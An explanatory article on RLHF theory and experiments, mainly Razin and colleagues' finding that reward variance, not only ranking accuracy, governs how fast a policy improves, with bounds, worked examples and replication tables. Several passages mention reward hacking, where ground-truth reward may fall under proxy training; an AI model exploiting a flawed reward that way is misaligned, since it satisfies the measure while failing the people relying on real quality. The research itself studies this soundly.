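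On NarrativeQA, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10. Common remedies such as higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for more varied outputs lowered this to between 0.01 and 0.08, while an initial phase of supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.54. For some data sets, a shorter phase with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with a full phase.

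The experiments support a causal link between low reward variance and slow learning, but they compare prompts under one reward function, not different reward models for the same policy. The models were small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start does not by itself imply slow training, because the gradient might grow quickly after the first few steps. In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved that low variance prevents this. They analysed *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which time corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time at which the policy's average reward on some prompt first exceeds its initial value by $\gamma$. Then

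$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\big\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\big\}}{8 L^2 J^2} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x')}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x',y)\big]\Big]^{-1/3}.$$

The variance is that of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The gain $\gamma$ can be in any reward with values between −1 and 1, including the ground-truth reward. If the reward model's scores vary little, the policy hardly changes, so none of these rewards can increase quickly.

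The constant in front depends on the maximum output length $L$, the KL coefficient $\lambda$ and the largest Jacobian norm $J$ that occurs before the gain. Longer outputs and a larger Jacobian weaken the bound. Because $\gamma$ cannot exceed 2, the KL coefficient affects the bound only above 10.5, a far stronger penalty than developers normally use. For a gain of 0.1 and outputs of up to 500 tokens, the constant is about $5.5 \times 10^{-9}/J^2$. The theorem is therefore not useful for forecasting how long a training run will take, but it is useful for showing how the bound changes with variance. Even that relation might not hold if the Jacobian grew greatly during training, although Razin and colleagues argue from their experiments that such growth does not make up for low variance in practice.

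The main step in the proof is a limit on how fast the variance can grow. Its rate of change is the product of two vectors, the gradient of the variance and the gradient of the training objective. Both are small when the variance is small. Writing $v(t)$ for the average variance at time $t$, with the KL term included in the reward, the proof shows that

$$\frac{dv}{dt} \le 24 L^2 J^2\, v^{4/3}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad v(t) \le \frac{v(0)}{\big(1 - 8L^2J^2\, v(0)^{1/3}\, t\big)^3}.$$

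The policy thus starts on a plateau where the slope and higher derivatives are all close to zero, and it takes time of order $v(0)^{-1/3}$ to leave it. Until then, its parameters can move only a short distance, which limits how much any reward can change.

The exponent of −1/3 means that a thousandfold fall in variance raises the lower bound on training time tenfold. This is probably conservative. The same paper proves an exponent of −1/2 for tabular policies, and repeating its proof with the tighter gradient limit gives −1/2 for language models too. A thousandfold fall in variance then raises the bound about 32 times. An exponent of −1/2 also matches the simplest case, where dividing all the scores by ten cuts the variance a hundredfold and, without a KL penalty, makes gradient flow take exactly ten times as long.

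The theorem gives only a lower bound on training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast improvement. The variance may come mostly from outputs that are too rare to influence the gradient, or the reward model may rank outputs in the wrong order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives a case in which training is slower with the reward that has the higher initial variance, because that variance collapses along the way.

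Proving that high variance brings progress requires a further assumption. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, assumes that the squared gradient norm is at least $c_{\min}$ times the variance. Under this assumption, one step raises the expected reward by at least $\eta\, c_{\min} \mathrm{Var}/4$ if the step size $\eta$ is small enough and the algorithm uses the best possible baseline. The constant $c_{\min}$ can be tiny, although the paper describes the conditions for the assumption as mild. At the start of training in the four-output example, the largest $c_{\min}$ that satisfies the assumption is 0.022 for model A and 0.25 for model B. The guarantee also applies only to the reward used in training, so the ground-truth reward may not improve.

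### Slow and fast reward models at almost any accuracy

A reward model's accuracy does not determine the spread of its scores, so it does not determine the speed of training. Razin and colleagues proved this for tabular policies. Their theorem covers any initial policy, any training prompt and any output $y^*$ whose ground-truth reward exceeds the policy's average by more than $\gamma$. At almost any level of accuracy, there are reward models with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the average ground-truth reward by $\gamma$, and others with which it takes a time of order $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid x)$ at most. The result holds for accuracy measured on any distribution of output pairs. The only exceptions are levels of accuracy that no reward model can have. For example, if three outputs are tied in the ground truth, no reward model can get exactly one of their pairs wrong.

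The proof constructs both reward models directly. To make a slow one, choose a large number $T$ and give every output a score between 0 and $1/T$. The scores can be in any order, so they can have any possible accuracy, but their standard deviation is below $1/T$. For a tabular policy and a training set of $|\mathcal{S}|$ prompts, the time to gain $\gamma$ is at least

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(1 - e^{-\gamma/2}\big)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]}},$$

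and this grows in proportion to $T$.

A reward model that trains the policy quickly can give $y^*$ a score of 1 and every other output a score between 0 and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid x)$. The order of the other outputs again determines its accuracy. Because $y^*$ scores so much higher than the others, training raises its probability $p$ at a rate of at least a constant times $p^2$, provided that the KL penalty is not too strong. One factor of $p$ comes from how fast the logit of $y^*$ changes, and the other from how much the logit affects the probability. Growth at a rate proportional to $p^2$ takes time proportional to one divided by the initial probability.

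In the most extreme comparison, the slow reward model is perfectly accurate, while the fast one ranks outputs correctly only in pairs that contain $y^*$. With 1,000 possible outputs, the fast model's accuracy is at most 0.2%.

The slow reward model in this proof is somewhat artificial, since multiplying its scores by $T$ would solve the problem. Razin and colleagues also mention a more realistic kind, such as Model A, which gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce and separates only the improbable ones. Model A already gives its rarest output a score of 1, so scaling up its scores to widen the other gaps would break the requirement that scores stay between −1 and 1.

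Training that is "fast" in the theorem's sense can still take impractically long. If an answer has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and the training time is proportional to the inverse of this number. A real language model that learned one good answer would also make similar answers more probable, whereas a tabular policy learns about each output separately. The theorem shows that accuracy alone cannot determine training speed, but it does not show how often reward models used in practice differ in this way.

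Both theorems assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients. The assumption about steps is reasonable because RLHF normally uses low learning rates. Exact gradients are less realistic because they account for every possible output, not just the sampled ones. In the four-output example, a group of eight samples has a 99% chance of not containing output 4. Such a group gives the training algorithm no information about output 4, however high that output's score.

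Accuracy is still important. The theorem on accuracy concerns how long training takes to reach a given gain, not the best result long training can achieve. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, which matters more the longer training continues.

### Why best-of-N sampling is different

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ sampled outputs, so the order of the scores matters but their spread does not. With a perfectly accurate reward model, the method always keeps an output with the highest ground-truth reward in the group, which is why Razin and colleagues could prove that such a model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

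In the four-output example, the policy's average ground-truth reward is −0.150. With two samples per prompt, model A raises it to 0.056, but model B raises it only to −0.094 because it misranks outputs 1 and 2. With 16 samples, A raises it to 0.494 and B to 0.480. B's mistake now rarely matters because the samples nearly always include one of the two better outputs, which B ranks correctly.

This contrast fits Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-N sampling better than the outcome of PPO. However, PPO also moves the policy farther, which could explain the finding too.

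### How fast the ground-truth reward rises

For a tabular policy, the initial rate of improvement has an exact formula. Let $V_{\mathrm{G}}$ be the policy's average ground-truth reward and $A_{\mathrm{G}}(y) = r_{\mathrm{G}}(y) - V_{\mathrm{G}}$ the ground-truth advantage of an output. Training on the reward model moves each logit at the rate $\pi_\theta(y) A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)$. A small change in that logit alters $V_{\mathrm{G}}$ by $\pi_\theta(y) A_{\mathrm{G}}(y)$ times the size of the change. Multiplying the two and adding up over all outputs gives

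$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm{G}}}{dt} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)^2\, A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)\, A_{\mathrm{G}}(y).$$

The formula applies to one prompt without a KL penalty. It also holds with a penalty at the start of training, when the penalty's gradient is zero. The table shows, in thousandths, how much each output adds to the rate in the four-output example.

| Output | Policy probability | Ground-truth advantage | Advantage under A | Contribution under A | Advantage under B | Contribution under B |
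|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.351 | −0.008 | 0.70 | 0.050 | −4.34 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.002 | 0.03 | −0.451 | −6.06 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.650 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.550 | 14.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.150 | 0.992 | 0.00 | 1.050 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 1.04 | | 3.74 |

The ground-truth reward initially rises at a rate of about 0.0010 under model A and 0.0037 under model B, so the less accurate reward model starts out 3.6 times as fast. Training with B pushes outputs 1 and 2 in the wrong direction, but the strong push towards output 3 outweighs both errors. Every output moves in the right direction under A, but slowly. Output 4, the best of the four, has little effect under either model because its squared probability is one in a million.

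The sum resembles a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. An ordinary covariance of the proxy and ground-truth rewards would weight each product of advantages by the output's probability. This sum uses the squared probability, which gives even more weight to common outputs. It is large only if the two rewards rise and fall together across the common outputs and the reward model gives those outputs clearly different rewards.

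One can measure the two requirements separately by writing the rate as

$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm{G}}}{dt} = \|\nabla V_{\mathrm{RM}}\| \cdot \|\nabla V_{\mathrm{G}}\| \cdot \cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction in which the reward model pushes the policy and the direction that would raise the ground-truth reward fastest. Model A's direction is almost ideal, with a cosine of 0.97, but its gradient norm is only 0.0048. Model B has a cosine of 0.096 and a gradient norm of 0.176. B's push is 37 times as strong and about a tenth as well aimed, which together account for its 3.6-fold lead.

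Judging by the proxy reward alone would greatly overstate that lead. The proxy reward initially rises at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm, about 1,300 times as fast under B as under A. Training directly on the ground-truth reward would raise the ground-truth reward at a rate of 0.049, 13 times as fast as training on B does. The ground truth's variance is only slightly higher than B's (0.153 versus 0.123), and nearly all of the difference in speed comes from B's errors.

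The example also shows how loose the lower bound on training time can be. For a gain of 0.1 in ground-truth reward, the tabular bound is about 3.0 units of time under A and 0.28 under B. If the initial rates persisted, the same gain would take about 96 units under A and 27 under B. The bounds put the two reward models in the right order here, but they differ by a factor of about 11, while the initial rates differ by a factor of 3.6. Like the variances, these rates depend on the common scale, and doubling all of a model's scores would double its rate.

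## An experiment that set variance against accuracy

The theorems describe idealised training, so they don't establish whether reward variance predicts the results of real training runs. Razin and colleagues tested this in the same paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025. They trained one policy separately with each of several reward models that differed in accuracy and variance, then compared both properties with the increase in ground-truth reward.

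### Set-up

Razin and colleagues made the initial policy by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a research language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 10,000 demonstrations from the AlpacaFarm data set. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. After removing samples with very long texts, the researchers used 33,135 samples to train reward models and another 8,284 for reinforcement learning. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the ground truth and relabelled all the preference pairs with it, so the training labels always agreed with the ground truth.

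The experiment used five reward models trained on the same prompts but with different outputs. Each model learned from two outputs of the initial policy for a different share of the prompts: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. For the remaining prompts, it learned from the original UltraFeedback pair, which came from other sources.

The researchers built the sixth reward model from ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This nearly removes the score gaps between outputs on those prompts but keeps their order, so the model's ranking accuracy is still 100%. For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy on ArmoRM's original scores.

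The experiment used RLOO, with three runs for each reward model and two sampled outputs per prompt. With only two outputs, the estimated advantage is the difference between their scores, so the reward variance determines the typical size of the training signal.

Training lasted six epochs. In the training software, one epoch covers only half of the prompts, so the first epoch used about 4,100 prompts and 8,300 outputs. To measure the results, the researchers sampled 10 outputs from the policy for each of 500 training prompts. Results on unseen test prompts were nearly identical.

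### How the reward models differed

The researchers normalised each reward model's scores, including ArmoRM's, after pooling them across prompts. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variation in a model's scores is between outputs for the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
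| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Artificial model | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs of outputs from the initial policy, and off-policy accuracy on the original UltraFeedback pairs. Training on more of the policy's own outputs made a reward model rank them more accurately and score them further apart. Across the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a Pearson correlation of 0.999, calculated from the table, so the experiment cannot separate their effects in ordinary reward models. Only the artificial model combines high on-policy accuracy with low variance.

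The researchers compressed the artificial model's scores on only half the prompts. If they had compressed the scores on every prompt, normalisation would have undone the change. The uncompressed half must therefore account for nearly all of the model's average variance of 0.111. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the average variance on the uncompressed prompts is about 0.222, not far below the ground truth's 0.256. Training with this model is thus similar to training on the ground truth with half the prompts contributing nothing.

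This is a valid but unusual example of a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. A more natural one would give similar scores to all likely outputs on most prompts. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of compressed prompts or the compression factor did not significantly change the trends.

### Results after one epoch

The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the gain in reward after the first epoch. The last row averages the reward variance with the accuracy over both kinds of pairs.

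| Property | Ground-truth gain, Pearson | Ground-truth gain, Spearman | Proxy gain, Pearson | Proxy gain, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.714 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.283 | 0.200 | −0.762 | 0.143 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.507 | −0.543 | −0.933 | −0.943 |
| Accuracy on both kinds of pairs | −0.397 | 0.200 | −0.870 | −0.486 |
| Variance and accuracy | 0.940 | 0.828 | 0.676 | 0.886 |

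Reward variance predicted the ground-truth gain much better than any measure of accuracy did, and the two combined predicted it best. Razin and colleagues expected accuracy to improve the prediction, because a rise in proxy reward brings a smaller rise in ground-truth reward when the reward model is inaccurate.

The ground-truth gains appear in a graph rather than a table, but only one ranking of the six reward models by gain fits all the published Spearman coefficients. The model trained with 50% on-policy pairs came first, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the artificial model, and finally the model trained without on-policy pairs.

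The perfectly accurate model produced less improvement than four models that ranked only 62% to 66% of the policy's output pairs correctly. This is the experiment's clearest evidence against judging reward models by accuracy alone. Variance alone is not a reliable predictor either. The last-placed model had nearly three times the variance of the perfectly accurate one and still improved the policy less, probably because its on-policy accuracy was 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The combined measure ranks these two models correctly, which partly explains its higher correlation.

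The equal weighting of variance and accuracy is somewhat arbitrary, because the two quantities have no common unit and the theory doesn't determine how to add them. Razin and colleagues also evaluated the combination on only a few reward models and reported no test on others. Its correlation of 0.940 therefore shows that the two properties complement each other in this experiment, but not that the formula would work elsewhere.

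The near-perfect correlation between variance and proxy gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured each proxy gain on the same normalised scale as the corresponding reward model's variance. The typical spread of scores within a prompt on that scale is about 0.79 for the reward model trained only on on-policy pairs and 0.33 for the artificial one. If every policy had improved by one such spread, the recorded gains would still have followed the order of the variances, and the gain for the first of these models would have been 2.4 times the gain for the second. The ground-truth gains do not have this problem because they are all measured on a single scale.

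### Longer training and distance from the initial policy

For about the first two epochs, training on a proxy could raise the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth, probably because ArmoRM, which served as the ground truth, had lower normalised variance than every trained proxy. The finding has no direct practical use, since developers who had the ground truth would hardly need a proxy, but it shows that a reward model's errors can do less harm than a weak training signal.

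The advantage did not last with further training. The ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under direct training, and under some it may have begun to fall because of reward hacking. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially likely to cause this. All the published correlations are for the first epoch, when the speed of improvement matters most and reward hacking has had little time to develop. A developer who trains for longer, or chooses the best checkpoint from a long run, could find a different order.

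Accurate reward models also tended to be more efficient in KL divergence. The policy didn't have to move as far from its starting point to reach a given ground-truth reward with the perfectly accurate model as with a less accurate one. Accuracy may therefore be the better guide if the main constraint is how far the policy can move without losing other abilities, while variance matters more if it is the amount of training.

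### How much six reward models can show

The correlations are based on six reward models, the five trained ones and the artificial one. The coefficients themselves confirm this. For six items without ties, Spearman's formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35},$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The sum is always an even number, so 0.886 and 0.943 are possible values. With seven untied items, the closest values are 0.893 and either 0.929 or 0.964. The researchers therefore left the run with the ground truth out of the calculation.

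With six reward models, chance alone would produce a Spearman coefficient at least as far from zero as 0.714 about 14% of the time. For the combined measure's 0.828, the probability is about 6%. The Pearson coefficients are similarly uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 0.07 to 0.98 for variance and from −0.89 to 0.69 for on-policy accuracy. Repeating each training run three times makes the measured gains more reliable but does not add reward models to the sample.

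The artificial model also strongly influences the result for accuracy, because its on-policy accuracy is 100%, while that of the other five models lies between 58.7% and 66.0%. It accounts for about 81% of the total squared deviation from the mean accuracy, so the Pearson correlation mostly depends on whether this one model did better or worse than the others. Razin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the negative correlations came from a set that includes this model and that other sets of reward models can give a different result.

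Without the artificial model, variance loses its advantage over on-policy accuracy. The two measures rank the five trained models identically, so both have a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the ground-truth gain. Off-policy accuracy has a correlation of −0.3. Including the artificial model is reasonable for testing the theorem, which says that a language model can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. It is less helpful for estimating how useful accuracy is for judging the reward models that developers actually train.

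### Four replications

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with Pythia-1B, a smaller model from the same family. In the first replication, they changed only the size of the policy. In the second, they also fine-tuned the initial policy on the preferred outputs in UltraFeedback instead of on AlpacaFarm. In the third, they used GRM-Gemma-2-2B, another public reward model, as the ground truth. In the fourth, they reused the reward models from the first replication but normalised their scores differently. The table shows the correlations with the ground-truth gain after one epoch, Pearson first and then Spearman.

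| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 / 0.714 | −0.283 / 0.200 | 0.940 / 0.828 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 / 0.428 | 0.290 / 0.028 | 0.892 / 0.828 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 / 0.086 | 0.050 / 0.371 | 0.286 / 0.371 |
| Pythia-1B, other ground truth | 0.391 / 0.600 | 0.264 / 0.771 | 0.732 / 0.714 |
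| Pythia-1B, other normalisation | 0.279 / 0.314 | 0.416 / 0.543 | 0.808 / 0.714 |

The strong relation between variance and ground-truth gain did not recur in the four replications. The Pearson correlation fell from 0.834 to between 0.26 and 0.41, and on-policy accuracy had a higher Spearman correlation than variance in three of them. The combined measure had the highest Pearson correlation in all four. Variance remained a good predictor of the proxy gain, with Pearson correlations between 0.66 and 0.94.

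The weakest results came from the policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Its outputs resembled those in the off-policy pairs, so the share of on-policy training data made less difference to the reward models. The variances of the five trained models ranged only from 0.685 to 0.755, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 in the main experiment. Razin and colleagues reasonably suggest that such small differences make variance less informative. This suggests that variance can help a developer choose only among reward models whose variances clearly differ.

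The replication with a different ground truth partly addresses the concern that ArmoRM is a model with errors of its own, though neither ground truth measures how people would have judged the outputs. In the replication, the combined measure still worked fairly well, but on-policy accuracy had the highest Spearman correlation. Razin and colleagues note that leaving out the off-policy pairs, and so averaging variance with on-policy accuracy alone, raised the combined measure's correlations to 0.809 and 0.828.

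For the last replication, the researchers divided each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance over the training prompts. Every reward model then began with an average variance of 1, so that average cannot explain the differences between these runs. The correlations in the table still use the variance under the original normalisation, which had a correlation of 0.936 with the proxy gain but only 0.279 with the ground-truth gain. The models may differ in other ways that affect training, such as how evenly the variance is spread over prompts. In the artificial model, half of the prompts still provide almost no signal after this normalisation.

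The published coefficients determine the order of the ground-truth gains in each replication, as they do in the main experiment, so the Spearman correlations can be recalculated without the artificial model.

| Experiment, five trained models only | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, Pythia-2.8B | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
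| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Pythia-1B, other ground truth | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Pythia-1B, other normalisation | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

On-policy accuracy predicted the order of the trained models at least as well as variance in all five experiments. Its advantage was largest in the experiment with the policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, the only one in which accuracy and variance were nearly uncorrelated among the trained models. With five models, even a correlation coefficient of 0.9 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The experiments also share a data set and a family of policies, so their results are not independent.

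The result for off-policy accuracy, meaning accuracy on other sources' outputs, is more consistent. The model trained without on-policy pairs always had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five trained models, but it came last in all five experiments. The artificial model, which combined perfect accuracy with low variance, came fifth in three experiments and third in the other two.

These results do not show that variance adds any information about ordinary reward models beyond what on-policy accuracy provides. But variance is easier to measure, because it requires only samples from the policy and the reward model's scores for them. On-policy accuracy also requires ground-truth labels for the policy's own outputs, which a developer has to collect again for each new policy. Variance could therefore be a useful first check even if it predicts no better than accuracy.

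### Tests by other researchers

No other group appears to have tested in 2025 or 2026 whether differences in reward variance between reward models predict the results of RLHF. The nearest follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, shares four of its five authors with the 2025 paper, so it is not independent. It proposes versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. For policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, these usually correlated better with the results of RLHF than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

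Lai and colleagues independently compared seven reward models, but they tested accuracy and fidelity as predictors of RLHF results, not reward variance. *MMR1* uses reward variance to choose training prompts, so it addresses how prompts differ under one reward rather than how reward models differ.

The most direct outside evidence comes from an attempt to increase the variance deliberately. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, adjust the scores of a group of sampled outputs before each update. Let $r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_n$ be the original scores, $p_i$ the policy's probability of output $i$, and $m$ and $M$ the lowest and highest scores allowed. The new scores $z_i$ are the solution of

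$$\max_{z}\; \sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i\,(z_i - r_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad M \ge z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_n \ge m.$$

The constraints keep the average score the same and prevent any output from scoring higher than a better one. With the average fixed, a larger sum of squares means a larger variance. The solution gives the best outputs $M$, the worst $m$, and any others a single value in between. The problem is not convex, which would normally make it difficult to solve, but Yang and colleagues found a fast algorithm.

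For example, suppose four equally likely outputs have scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their average is 0 and their variance is 0.035. The adjustment changes the first two scores to 1 and the last two to −1, which raises the variance to 1. It also creates a tie within each half, so two of the six pairs are no longer ranked. If the original ranking was right, accuracy falls from 100% to 67%.

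Yang and colleagues report that training with the adjusted scores was significantly more efficient than with ordinary GRPO. This supports the idea that larger score gaps between likely outputs can speed up learning, even if some ranking detail is lost. But they adjusted the scores during training, so the result doesn't show that a developer can use variance to tell which of several unmodified reward models will produce the best policy.

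## Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, because the policy determines which outputs the reward model scores and how often. The same reward model can therefore give one policy a strong training signal and another almost none.

In the four-output example, the policy improved slowly with Model A because Model A gives outputs 1, 2 and 3 nearly the same score, and the policy produced output 4 only once in a thousand samples. If a stronger policy produces the four outputs with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4, it improves faster with Model A than with the other reward model, even though both models' scores stay the same.

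| Policy | Variance under A | Variance under B | Initial ground-truth rate under A | Initial ground-truth rate under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 0.123 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 |
| Stronger | 0.232 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

Model A's variance is now more than 200 times as large as before, and A improves the stronger policy about 1.6 times as fast as B does.

### Two reward models and two groups of policies

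Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this reversal for tabular policies. For a prompt with two good outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, reward model 1 gives $y_1$ a score of 1 and every other output −1. Reward model 2 does the same for $y_2$.

The theorem compares two groups of policies, all of which start with the same average ground-truth reward $V_0$. Policies in the first group produce $y_1$ with probability at least $c$ and $y_2$ with probability at most $1/T^2$, where $T$ can be arbitrarily large. The second group has the same bounds with $y_1$ and $y_2$ swapped.

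When one output scores 1 and all others −1, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the high-scoring output. For a policy that produces $y_1$ 20% of the time, reward model 1 has a variance of 0.64. Reward model 2 has a variance of at most $4/T^2$, and since low variance slows learning, its training time has a lower bound that grows with $T$. For a gain of $\gamma$ in ground-truth reward and a training set of $|\mathcal{S}|$ prompts, the theorem gives

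$$t_\gamma \le \frac{2|\mathcal{S}|}{(1-\rho)^3}\left(\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{\rho}\right) \text{ with model 1}, \qquad t_\gamma \ge \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1-e^{-\gamma/2}\right)T \text{ with model 2}.$$

Here $\rho = (V_0+\gamma+1)/(r_{\mathrm{G}}(y_1)+1)$ is the probability of $y_1$ that guarantees the gain even if every other output has the worst possible reward. Both good outputs must have a ground-truth reward above $V_0 + \gamma$, and the first bound also requires a weak KL penalty. For the second group of policies, the two reward models swap roles.

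For example, let $V_0 = 0$, $r_{\mathrm{G}}(y_1) = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $c = 0.2$, with a single training prompt. If the policy produces $y_2$ once in 100 million samples, then $T$ is 10,000. Training takes at most 70 units of time with reward model 1 and at least 345 with reward model 2. The actual time with reward model 2 would be in the millions, because the probability of $y_2$ grows at a rate proportional to its square.

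All the policies start at the same quality, so the difference in speed does not come from one group starting out better. Any metric that ignores the policy, including ranking accuracy, gives each reward model a single value, so it ranks the two models the same way for both groups and must be wrong for one of them. But these are extreme reward models, each of which distinguishes only one output from the rest, and the theorem does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

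### A test with public reward models

Razin and colleagues looked for reversals by training three policies with four public reward models, chosen for their different RewardBench scores. The scores were 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B. The policies were Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, both fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. The researchers ran RLOO three times for each combination of policy and reward model, with one full pass over the prompts.

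| Policy | Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Proxy gain | Ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.322 | **0.176** |
| | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 0.705 | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.639 | 0.474 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.562 | 0.737 | 0.484 | 0.278 |
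| | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 | 0.716 | 0.487 | 0.280 |
| | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 0.737 | 0.743 | **0.320** |
| | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.898 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.323 | 0.758 | 0.232 | **0.124** |
| | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.261 | 0.731 | 0.194 | 0.105 |
| | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.299 | 0.751 | 0.213 | 0.097 |
| | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.336 | 0.647 | 0.339 | 0.101 |

A different reward model performed best for each policy. For Pythia-1B, the lead of GRM-Gemma-2-2B over RM-Tulu-V2-8B was smaller than the variation between runs, but the leads for the other two policies were clearly larger than this variation.

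RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the largest proxy gain for every policy, but its ground-truth gain ranked last for two policies and third for the other. Its ground-truth gains were only 23% to 31% as large as its proxy gains, compared with 53% to 57% for the two GRM models, with each reward on its own normalised scale. Its low on-policy accuracy is the likely reason. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's own output pairs would not have revealed the problem, since RM-Gemma-2B scored 80.0% and GRM-Gemma-2-2B scored 80.2%, but RewardBench did rank RM-Gemma-2B last.

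Reward variance alone predicted the ground-truth gain poorly here. Its Spearman correlation with the gain, calculated from the table, is −0.8 for Pythia-1B, −0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0 for the Instruct policy. The correlations for on-policy accuracy are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. With only four reward models, no single coefficient means much, but the results fit the earlier finding that a wide spread of scores helps only if the reward model is also accurate enough.

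The policy also affected the level of variance. Each reward model had only 50% to 57% as much variance with the Instruct policy as with the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and the ground-truth gains were less than half as large. Low variance may have contributed to the smaller gains, but the Instruct policy probably had less room to improve. The gains are also not in the same units, because the researchers normalised rewards separately for each policy.

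### How often the order changed

The additional experiments give weaker support for the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues repeated the test with three policies of about 3 billion parameters, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest gain for all three. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains from the four reward models were between 0.091 and 0.099, too close to rank.

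They also trained the three smaller policies with GRPO instead of RLOO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was again the best reward model for Pythia-1B, this time by a wide margin. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the four reward models produced nearly equal gains, between 0.274 and 0.290, although RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a clear lead under RLOO. The algorithm may influence which reward model is best, or the lead under RLOO may have been partly due to chance.

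Together, these experiments cover nine combinations of policy and algorithm. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest RewardBench score, produced the largest gain in five of them. In the other four, its gain was 3%, 13%, 16% and 49% smaller than the best. Choosing a reward model by a general ranking was thus a reasonable first guess in this small set, but it was badly wrong in one case.

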